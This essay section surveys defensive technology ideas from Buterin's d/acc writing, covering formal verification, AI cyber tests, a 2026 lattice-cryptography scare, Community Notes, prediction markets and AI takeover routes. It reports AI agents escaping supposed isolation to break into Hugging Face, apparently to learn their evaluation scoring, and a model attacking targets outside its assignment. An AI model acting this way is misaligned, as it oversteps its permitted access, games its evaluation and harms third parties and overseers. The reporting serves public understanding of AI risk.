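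The best argument for including blockchains is that the other cyber tools don't protect users from whoever operates a service. A hardened phone doesn't help an opposition group whose bank has closed its account. Money that sits on a blockchain without being stolen is also unusually good evidence of security, because the code is public and a successful thief gets the money at once. These points justify including blockchains on the map as shared records for people who can't agree on whom to trust to keep them, which is a smaller role than Buterin gives them. The passport proof, for instance, works without a blockchain, although a blockchain could hold the register.

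The absence of an operator is also a matter of degree. In 2016 a thief drained an investment fund on Ethereum called The DAO, and most of the network adopted new software that moved the money back. Doing so took a public argument and split the community, so it was much harder than phoning a bank to reverse a payment.

### Open hardware and machine-checked proofs

All these tools depend on the device doing what its maker claims. Buterin's September 2025 essay on openness and verifiability therefore extends the domain to hardware. Publishing the source code achieves little if the device runs something else, and a buyer normally can't look inside a chip without destroying it. The hardware designer Andrew Huang has shown that infrared light can reveal much of a chip's layout through the back of the silicon, if the packaging leaves the back exposed. The method can detect a crude substitution but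 may miss a small change to the circuits.

In 2026 Buterin began using the term "sanctuary technologies" for free and open-source tools that let people talk, work, save and cooperate even under outside pressure. The phrase is more modest than the techno-optimism of 2023, because a sanctuary protects the people inside it even if a struggle for power elsewhere goes badly. The idea suits encrypted messengers and AI models run on a personal laptop better than it suits the bio domain, where one person's safety depends heavily on what the neighbours do.

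Anyone can inspect open code, but reviewers miss mistakes. Formal verification replaces their judgement with a proof. Developers write a precise specification of what a program must do, for instance that no transaction ever spends more than the account holds. They then prove mathematically that the program meets the specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A small, well-studied program checks each step of the proof.

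Formal proofs of software have required a lot of labour. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took many person-years. AI could reduce that labour by writing the proofs. The checker rejects a faulty proof whoever or whatever wrote it, so developers can use proofs from a model they don't trust. In February 2026, Buterin argued that developers should use only half of AI's gains to work faster and the other half to improve security, through more tests, more formal proofs and several independent versions of the same software. In his earlier scene set in 2042, personal AI assistants check the proofs behind the privacy tools before users share any data.

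AI-assisted formal verification is probably the most important addition to the domain since 2023. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so defenders can skip much of the dangerous middle stretch in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-hunting. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so a verified program can still fail if the specification omits an attack or the hardware leaks information through its timing or power use. A person also has to read the specification, because giving that job to AI would bring back the problem of trust.

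### What AI did for attackers and defenders in 2025 and 2026

The best public test of AI for cyber defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams built systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to a patch at 45 minutes.

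The systems repaired about 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found. That is well above the half that defenders need in the simple model, but it overstates how well the systems would do in practice, because a patch counted in the contest if it passed the organisers' checks. In ordinary use, the volunteers who maintain the software have to review each patch before anyone can install it. DARPA arranged for the teams to release their systems as open source, which suits d/acc but also makes them available to attackers.

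The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Nobody was monitoring the simulated network, and it set off no alarms that would have stopped the model, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

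This makes ordinary monitoring more valuable, since a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. The organizations most at risk are those that, like the simulated one, have no security staff. They could use similar models to test their own networks, but they might be held responsible if a model broke into someone else's. The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent.

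Something like this had already happened outside a simulation. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the evaluation scored them.

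The victim went public four days before OpenAI identified the source, so outside defences evidently mattered at least as much as OpenAI's own controls. The breach also weakens the case for giving a few trusted organizations a long head start with powerful cyber tools, because almost anyone would have included OpenAI among them. Buterin wants protection that doesn't assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and the incident is good evidence for that view. It is weaker evidence that his tools are enough, because the agents were supposed to be isolated, and sandboxes, one of the best-established tools on his list, rely on isolation.

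### The alarm over cryptography in late 2026

A machine-checked proof about an encryption program usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. People believe they are because experts have failed for decades to solve them efficiently, but by late 2026 AI models were solving other mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve.

RSA, which protects much internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and most newer cryptographic systems rely on the mathematics of elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer would break both, though nobody has built one yet. The American standards institute NIST has therefore approved replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

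The underlying problem, called learning with errors (LWE), is to recover a secret list of numbers s from a published random table A and the published list b = As + e, where e is a list of small random errors and all the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. School algebra would recover s if there were no errors, but no efficient method is known when they are included. In plain LWE every entry in A is random, so a table with n rows and n columns needs n² numbers. Ring and module LWE build the table from repeating patterns, which makes keys much smaller but might also give an attacker something to exploit. A public key in the middle version of ML-KEM, which uses module LWE, takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 15,632 in the corresponding version of FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE.

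On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers lattice results found with unreleased Claude models. Rumours soon spread that AI had broken modern encryption. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) traces how the rumours grew through a speculative story in Nature and a cryptic post that pointed to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose and respond to cryptographic breaks.

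Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. Their main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some ring and module LWE problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) confirms that this is a significant advance in theory. But at the sizes used in practice, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible.

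Two invented formulas show how both can be true. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1000, so the new one is far slower. At n = 16,384, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one takes 2^2744, so the new one is faster. The danger is that someone will improve the new method until it is faster at practical sizes. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the real systems easier to break.

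Anthropic reported no better attack on plain LWE, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind plain LWE, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence of security. The AI research therefore lowered confidence in one family of systems and raised it in another. For this reason, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor and member of the group, had argued before the papers came out that people should test existing systems with the most advanced models, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*.

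A second claim is much harder to assess. On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects the government's own, issued a joint statement with two other agencies. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider these "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the cryptography.

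A US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency's guidance calls for removing methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, though the agency does not claim that anyone has broken them, and that the lattice standards remain unchanged. Geller (2026) reported the next day, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

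The table shows where matters stand for the main mathematical foundations of the cyber domain.

| Foundation | Examples of use | Against a large quantum computer | Anthropic's published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Ethereum signatures, many zero-knowledge proofs | Broken | Doesn't apply |
| Structured lattices (ring and module LWE) | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | No practical attack known | Weaker in theory, with no practical attack |
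| Plain lattices (LWE) | FrodoKEM | No practical attack known | No new attack, and some added support |
| Hash functions | Some signatures and zero-knowledge proofs | Weakened, but larger sizes compensate | Doesn't apply |

A break in elliptic-curve cryptography would hurt the tools on Buterin's list in different ways. Thieves could forge signatures and empty wallets. Impostors could forge many of the compact proofs of citizenship, although in most designs the old proofs would still not reveal who made them. Adversaries could also read encrypted messages sent before the break if they had stored them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing messages for this purpose.

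CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because breaking the systems they replace would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of both failing is 1 per cent. Software should also make it easy to replace a scheme quickly. But someone quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that attackers rarely target the cryptography itself, because faulty software is easier to exploit. The Bybit theft fits that pattern.

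### Buterin's reply

Buterin called Anthropic's findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms others only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Buterin was concerned not only about key exchange and signatures but also about fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A hospital could use it to have an outside company analyse patient records without letting the company see them. The efficient schemes use structured lattices, so the new result affects them. Another scheme, GSW, is unaffected when it uses plain LWE, but it is very slow.

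He concluded that "we desperately need" alternative foundations for this kind of cryptography, at least as a backup. He suggested hiding a computation inside a mathematical object of around one gigabyte, and hiding many computations together so that they conceal each other. The eventual goal is obfuscation, publishing a program that anyone can run but nobody can look inside to understand how it works. He thinks the size is acceptable because the inputs and outputs stay small. The proposal is a research direction, and it is risky because people have had less time to find flaws in new cryptographic ideas. Until these ideas mature, hybrids and plain lattice schemes offer more protection, with known drawbacks.

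He also complained about secrecy. He wanted the laboratories to publish such findings through open science or, if that was too dangerous, at least to name the affected algorithms and state the scale of the problem. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances* reports him writing that hints without evidence were turning cryptography into "a toxic social game" in which people compete for access to leaks. Knodel puts more of the blame on the audience and thinks everyone should have waited patiently for the disclosure.

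Knodel has the stronger argument about Anthropic's papers, which came out two weeks after the first cryptographers had seen them, with an independent assessment on the same day. Buterin's complaint applies more strongly to the discovery behind the NSA's warning. Naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look, which is a serious risk when some of them have capable models of their own. But until it is named, people who haven't been told which algorithm it is can't judge which systems to replace first, and the laboratories have to prevent the method from being stolen in a year when attackers, some of them AI agents, have broken into well-defended companies.

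## Information defence and tools for group decisions

Community Notes is the essays' leading example of info defence. Twitter, now X, launched it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short fact-checks, called notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Contributors need a verified phone number, a clean record and six months of activity on the site, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026).

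At first, Twitter published a note if at least 84 per cent of its raters found it helpful, so a large enough group of like-minded users could publish whatever it wanted. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) dates the end of simple voting to 28 February 2022. The algorithm that replaced it selects notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

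### How the algorithm selects a note

The method comes from film recommendation, as *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains. A streaming service has a huge, mostly empty table of viewers and films, and it predicts the missing ratings from patterns in the ones it has. Community Notes does the same with raters and notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula for the predicted rating r of a note n by a user u:

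r = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- r runs from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful)
- μ is a general mean, the same for every rating
- i_u is the rater's leniency
- i_n is the note's helpfulness
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of opinion

The program infers which side each rater and note is on from the ratings alone. It searches for the values that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, which places raters who tend to approve the same notes near each other on the axis. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product f_u × f_n is positive and accounts for approval that comes from shared opinion. The helpfulness term i_n accounts for the approval that neither opinion nor leniency explains.

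A note qualifies when i_n reaches 0.40. Wojcik's team set that threshold in 2022, and *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still gives it as the core rule. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes a second condition, that the note's position must be less than 0.5 from the centre of the axis. X has also added checks for groups of raters who act together and a waiting period in which it gathers more ratings on promising notes.

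Suppose 20 people in two camps, at +1 and −1 on the axis, rate a note. Nobody is unusually lenient, and μ is 0.5. The table gives the note's helpfulness in four cases, first for the simplest exact fit and then with the penalties that the 2022 version put on large values. Those penalties are five times heavier on helpfulness than on opinion, so the program attributes as much of the ratings as it can to opinion before attributing any to helpfulness.

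| Who rates the note | Who finds it helpful | Approval | i_n, exact fit | i_n with penalties | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from each camp | One camp only | 50% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 from each camp | Everyone | 100% | 0.50 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 18 from one camp, 2 from the other | Only the 18 | 90% | 0 | 0.02 | No |
| 18 from one camp, 2 from the other | Everyone | 100% | 0.50 | 0.36 | No |

The third note would have passed the old 84 per cent rule but fails here, because a position of 0.5 on the axis predicts all 20 ratings exactly: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the camp that likes it and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the camp that doesn't. The fourth note fails even though everyone likes it, because two ratings from the other camp are too little evidence of broad appeal.

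This strictness also makes notes easy to block. If one of the 20 raters in the second row switched to "not helpful", the note's helpfulness would drop from 0.43 to 0.39 and X wouldn't show the note. One vote matters less when a note has hundreds of ratings, but an organized group can cast many. Columbia Journalism Review describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting it reached helpful status after about three hours. The channel behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The appeal may not have caused the change, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

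### What the notes do to false posts

In April 2022, Twitter's own researchers surveyed 15,935 users and showed a random subset of them a note along with a misleading tweet. Notes that the algorithm rated highly made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In their later experiment on the live site, users who could see notes on posts were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet them.

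The best independent study is *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed 40,074 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. For each post that received a note, they built a comparison from other posts that never received one but had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the noted posts gained 45.7 per cent fewer reposts than their comparisons. When the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect in that hour, which suggests that the comparison was fair.

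Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by only 11.4 per cent, from an average of 2,230 to 1,975. The two percentages together imply that about three quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that a note attached within 12 hours halves reposts, while one attached after 48 hours reduces them by less than 10 per cent. Bloomberg calculated in 2023 that a typical note on false posts about the Israel-Hamas war took more than seven hours to appear.

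In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, only 16.9 per cent of the posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. If the other posts spread equally widely, the notes reduced reposts across the whole sample by only about 2 per cent. Some of those other posts didn't need correcting, so the missing notes matter less than this figure suggests. Even so, Community Notes is much better at correcting individual posts than at limiting misinformation in general.

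### AI writers and other platforms

X has tried to raise that share with AI. In June 2025 it let developers build bots that write notes, and in February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, which its language model, Grok, drafts and then revises based on contributors' suggestions. People still rate every note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written, bot-written and Collaborative Notes over the new system's first three months.

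| Who writes the note | Share that reached helpful status | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 9.0% | 23 |
| A bot | 14.1% | 12 |
| Grok with contributors' suggestions | 1.8% | 5 |

The bots' lead doesn't show that they write better notes than people, because they may choose posts that are easier to check. Collaborative Notes did poorly partly because they had few raters. A note needs at least five ratings before the algorithm can score it, and half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions. Each revision also needs new ratings, and only about 41 per cent of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

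Contributors' suggestions improved the drafts. The largest gains came from suggestions that disputed the draft's main claim, while suggestions from people at the extremes of the opinion axis helped less. The collaborative notes also reached neglected posts, since 76.5 per cent of the posts they covered had no other proposed note. The arrangement has a weakness for d/acc, because the company that runs the site now also supplies Grok, which writes the drafts. A bias in Grok could affect which facts people get to rate, even though the raters make the final decision.

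Other companies have adopted the idea. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, and De and colleagues list YouTube and TikTok among the other adopters. The University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes* describes how a note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads also needs support from contributors who normally disagree, with disagreement judged only from their past ratings. Wider adoption makes the method less dependent on the owner of X, but each company still controls its own version.

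### Agreement and truth

An algorithm that finds agreement between camps can miss the truth, because both camps can share a mistake or a correct note can offend one of them. Whether their agreement is good evidence depends on the kinds of mistakes they make.

Suppose half of all proposed notes are accurate, the two camps judge independently, and each approves 70 per cent of the accurate notes. The camp that an inaccurate note favours approves it 80 per cent of the time, and the other camp approves it 10 per cent of the time. Both camps then approve 49 per cent of the accurate notes and 8 per cent of the inaccurate ones, so 86 per cent of the notes that pass are accurate. But if the inaccurate notes fit a belief that both camps hold, and each camp approves 80 per cent of them, both approve 64 per cent, and only 43 per cent of the notes that pass are accurate. Picking notes at random would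 do better, since half of them would be accurate.

Agreement therefore filters out partisan falsehoods well but popular misconceptions poorly. Its effectiveness also depends on which disagreements the algorithm can detect. The algorithm uses a single axis of opinion, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). In a country divided by religion and region as well as by party, people at opposite ends of that axis might still share a prejudice against a third group.

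Alimohammadi and colleagues think the rules for contributors make matters worse. Since September 2022, people have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict. This gives them a reason to guess what the majority will think. After the change, the share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and controversial posts received fewer notes than others.

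Alimohammadi and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between these people's ratings and how well a note matched their opinions fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers interpret this as conformity, but it could also mean that people had begun to judge notes more on their merits, which is the program's aim. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter that October and the program's rapid growth afterwards could also have affected the ratings. Long-standing raters changed more than newcomers, which supports the conformity explanation but doesn't prove it. Their proposed remedy, giving more weight to people whose ratings are steady even when they dissent, seems worth trying in either case.

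Published Community Notes have mostly been accurate where somebody has checked. In a 2024 study in JAMA, medical researchers examined 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. The filter should do well on vaccines, because good sources exist and the camps disagree sharply. Wojcik's team also deliberately preferred missing good notes to publishing bad ones, so the usual failure is that no note appears. This does less harm than a false correction but leaves readers without help on the most divisive questions.

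Another reply is that the alternatives have the same problem. A panel of experts can also share a mistake, and about 70 per cent of Republicans in one American survey thought fact-checkers favoured one side. A correction that half the audience rejects in advance does little good even if it is true. This is a reason to use agreement to decide which corrections to display, but not to treat the lack of a note as a sign that a post is accurate.

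### Prediction markets

A prediction market eventually pays out according to what happens, so it can reward people for being right even when everybody disagrees with them. A typical contract pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70 per cent expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 50 per cent expects to gain 10 cents by betting against. Their trades move the price until the two sides balance, and people read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance.

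A prediction market's price can differ widely from its traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski showed. Suppose all traders have the same amount of money and stake all of it. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 60 cents, the buyer puts up 60 cents and an opponent puts up 40, so buyers must supply 60 per cent of the money. The price therefore shows only that 60 per cent of traders put the chance above 60 per cent. The average belief could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if the buyers put the chance barely above 60 and the rest put it at zero, to about 84 per cent, if the buyers are certain and the rest are just below 60. Real traders rarely stake everything, and other economists have found that under milder assumptions the price comes close to the average belief, weighted by wealth.

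Prediction markets have a good but not spectacular record. Researchers at the University of Iowa compared their small election market with 964 polls from five American presidential elections and found the market closer to the result 74 per cent of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures opinion on the day, and that polls did better than the market once adjusted for the usual drift before an election. In another test, researchers traded on whether 41 psychology findings would hold up in repeat experiments. The market favoured the correct outcome 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a survey of the same people.

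Buterin valued prediction markets in 2023 for summarizing fast-moving news, such as the fight over Sam Altman's job at OpenAI, but he called thin trading a major practical flaw. Outside a few famous questions, hardly anyone has a reason to trade. A sponsor can help by paying for an automated trader that always offers a price. Under the standard formula, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, if the sponsor risks $100, anyone can push the price from 50 to 60 per cent for about $32. If 50 per cent was correct, the manipulator loses only about $3 on average. For the same push to cost $32,000, the sponsor would have to risk $100,000. Buterin hopes AI traders will supply the missing trades, since they could work for profits too small to interest a person.

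Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested manipulation by placing random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, which uses play money. Prices partly recovered, but the effect was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to move. In busy markets, it can be hard to tell manipulation from informed betting. Before the 2024 American election, a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through several accounts on Polymarket, a blockchain-based market. Many people suspected he was trying to create momentum for Trump, but he had commissioned his own polls and won about $85 million.

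Insiders are a different problem, because they make the price more accurate. In early January 2026, a new Polymarket account made more than $400,000 when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before the capture, it had placed about $32,000 in bets that he would soon lose power. The following month, Israeli prosecutors charged two people with using classified information to bet on military operations. A market that reveals a secret raid before it starts may get soldiers killed. Such markets also give officials a financial interest in events they control. The usual defence of insider trading, that it gets information to the public sooner, is therefore weak when the subject is war.

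Prediction markets also need someone to decide what happened. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States paid out as if Ukraine had agreed, although it had not yet done so. Holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, and one holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes in this case. Voting weighted by token holdings can be as open to abuse as a single referee. In February 2026, Buterin himself complained that prediction markets had drifted towards sports and short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, which bring in money but give society little information.

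### Finding common ground with pol.is

Many group decisions don't depend on a fact that events could settle. For these, agreement can itself be the goal, so the objection about truth matters much less. A town choosing between a park and a car park, for example, mainly needs an outcome its residents can accept. Pol.is, which predates Community Notes, is designed for such questions.

Participants in pol.is write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply, which leaves little opportunity for quarrels. The software represents each person's votes as a point in a space with one dimension per statement, then reduces this space to a flat map that preserves as much of the variation as possible. It then groups people who vote alike into a few distinct clusters. Wojcik and colleagues point out that Community Notes instead places people along a continuous axis.

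Pol.is ranks statements by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. A statement backed by 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one has 80 per cent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher. Taiwan used the software in 2015 in a dispute over Uber. The company's supporters and opponents turned out to share demands about insurance and registration that the government could write into rules.

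Vague statements do well under this formula, because almost everyone can agree that a policy should be fair. The software also can't decide who belongs to the group. Ethereum's community had this problem in 2016, when it used Carbonvote to gauge opinion on reversing the theft from The DAO. Carbonvote weighted votes by how much ether people held, so a few rich holders dominated. Buterin would rather combine several signs of membership, such as attendance at events, contributions to Ethereum's code and holdings of ether. That makes a vote harder to buy, but somebody still has to choose the signs, and that choice can decide a close vote.

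### Scam warnings at the moment of signing

A cryptocurrency wallet can protect its owner without a group vote because it controls the last step before the money leaves. Many thefts begin when a website requests a signature that looks like a login but gives the site permission to withdraw the owner's tokens. Newer warning tools, such as the application Fire, which Buterin recommended, first run the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and show the owner in plain words what would leave the wallet. This can expose a scam site that nobody has reported yet.

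Attackers have found ways around transaction simulation. In a case the security firm Scam Sniffer reported in January 2025, a site changed the state of its contract after the simulation but before the victim signed, and the victim lost about $460,000. Simulation also can't help people who intend to make the payment. Someone sending savings to a romance scammer will see an accurate description of the transaction and approve it.

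Evidence from web browsers suggests that people heed well-designed warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013 and found that users ignored fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. But they ignored 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, many of which were false alarms. A wallet that warns users about scams therefore has to keep false alarms rare. If one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 99 per cent of scams but also flags 1 per cent of honest payments, only about one warning in 100 is genuine, and users would learn to ignore the warnings.

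### Persuasion in private conversation

In his 2025 essay, Buterin lists info defence as the answer to an AI that "convinces us", whether to trust it or to distrust each other. The evidence that AI can persuade people has become much stronger since then. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more worrying result, because giving money takes more commitment than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind. However, the ratio doesn't show how many people gave, and people who have agreed to take part in a study may listen more patiently than they would at home.

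An earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in Science in 2025, helps explain where this ability comes from. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models packed their replies with facts and claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

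Community Notes can do little directly about private conversations. A note needs a public post that many people can see, raters from opposing camps, and several hours. A private conversation has only one reader and may have its effect within ten minutes. Building notes into browsers, as Buterin has suggested, would extend them to any public page but not to a chat. Prediction markets and pol.is are no better suited to the problem, because they have no effect unless someone consults them.

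The tools could help indirectly. If thousands of people hear the same false claim in separate chats, it will probably surface in public, where volunteers can correct it. A person's own AI assistant could then compare what that person hears with published notes and market prices. The assistant would need to run on the person's own device, because a central service that read everyone's conversations to protect them would be a surveillance system. Buterin's wish for local assistants fits this role well. But a one-sided selection of true facts can persuade as well as a lie, and a database of false claims won't identify it.

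AI can also persuade people of the truth. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Conversation therefore works as a defence, at least with people who agree to talk. But attackers can reach people more easily, because a persuasive AI companion or salesman can seek out its audience, while someone who has just been deceived has no particular reason to ask for a second opinion.

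When persuasion aims at a particular act, it may be easier to put checks on the act than on the conversation. The spending limits and extra approvals that Buterin proposes for wallets work regardless of what the owner has been persuaded to believe, and a company can impose similar checks on an employee who has been talked into handing over a password. No such check exists for a vote, and a free society wouldn't want one. Private political persuasion is therefore the largest gap in this domain. The existing tools were built for public debate, which fewer people may be using to make up their minds.

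## Defence against advanced AI when time is short

Air filters, verified software and better public debate all take years to spread, and advanced AI may arrive before they do. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. People in AI safety argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. If so, the world can't concentrate only on building good things, as it could if strong AI were half a century away. Somebody also has to slow the dangerous work, which means passing laws that powerful people will dislike. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

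Readers who discussed the 2023 essay online raised a worry about AI much like Nielsen's worry about recipes for ruin. People lived with smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer for years before fixing them, but they might not get a second chance with an AI much more capable than its makers.

One reply is that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. If an AI's effectiveness grew with the logarithm of its computing power, a system with a million units would be only twice as effective as one with a thousand. People who still controlled most of the world's computers and weapons could then fight a rogue system with older AI systems they trusted. Nobody knows whether returns diminish that quickly, so the reply makes disaster less certain but does not show that it is unlikely.

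### Three routes to a takeover

In 2025 Buterin considered what he called the least convenient world, where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away. He described three ways an AI could take over. It could hack our computers, which is a problem for cyber defence. It could create a super-plague, which is a problem for bio defence. Or it could persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, which is a problem for info defence. The same tools also protect against criminals and natural epidemics, so the work is useful even if no AI ever attacks people.

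The tools still need time, and Buterin was wary of the usual ways to gain it. His example was SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made developers liable if they took too little care. Buterin thought the cost threshold was already out of date, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million and the expense of newer models was shifting from training to use.

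He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. He therefore wanted measures that would survive changes in technology and leave little room for exemptions.

### Liability

The first measure is liability, which lets people sue whoever caused them harm. Buterin considers four groups who might have to pay.

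| Who would pay | Argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They decide exactly what the AI does | Many couldn't pay for a catastrophe |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | They have money and influence over safety | An open model may have no deployer |
| Developers, who build the AI | They also have money and influence over safety | Others can alter an open model after its release |
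| Owners of equipment that an AI takes over | They would have a reason to secure it beforehand | They may be victims who did their best |

He likes user liability because it favours AI that keeps responding to its user over AI that acts by itself. He compares the first kind to a "mecha suit" for the mind. User liability also gives companies less reason to spy on customers or block whole regions. Some users have no money to pay damages, but the average customer does, so developers would still compete to offer products that don't get their customers sued.

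Holding the fourth group liable is the most original suggestion and the closest to the rest of his programme. If a hospital or a gene-synthesis firm had to pay for the damage an AI did after hacking its machines, it would have a reason to secure them before any attack.

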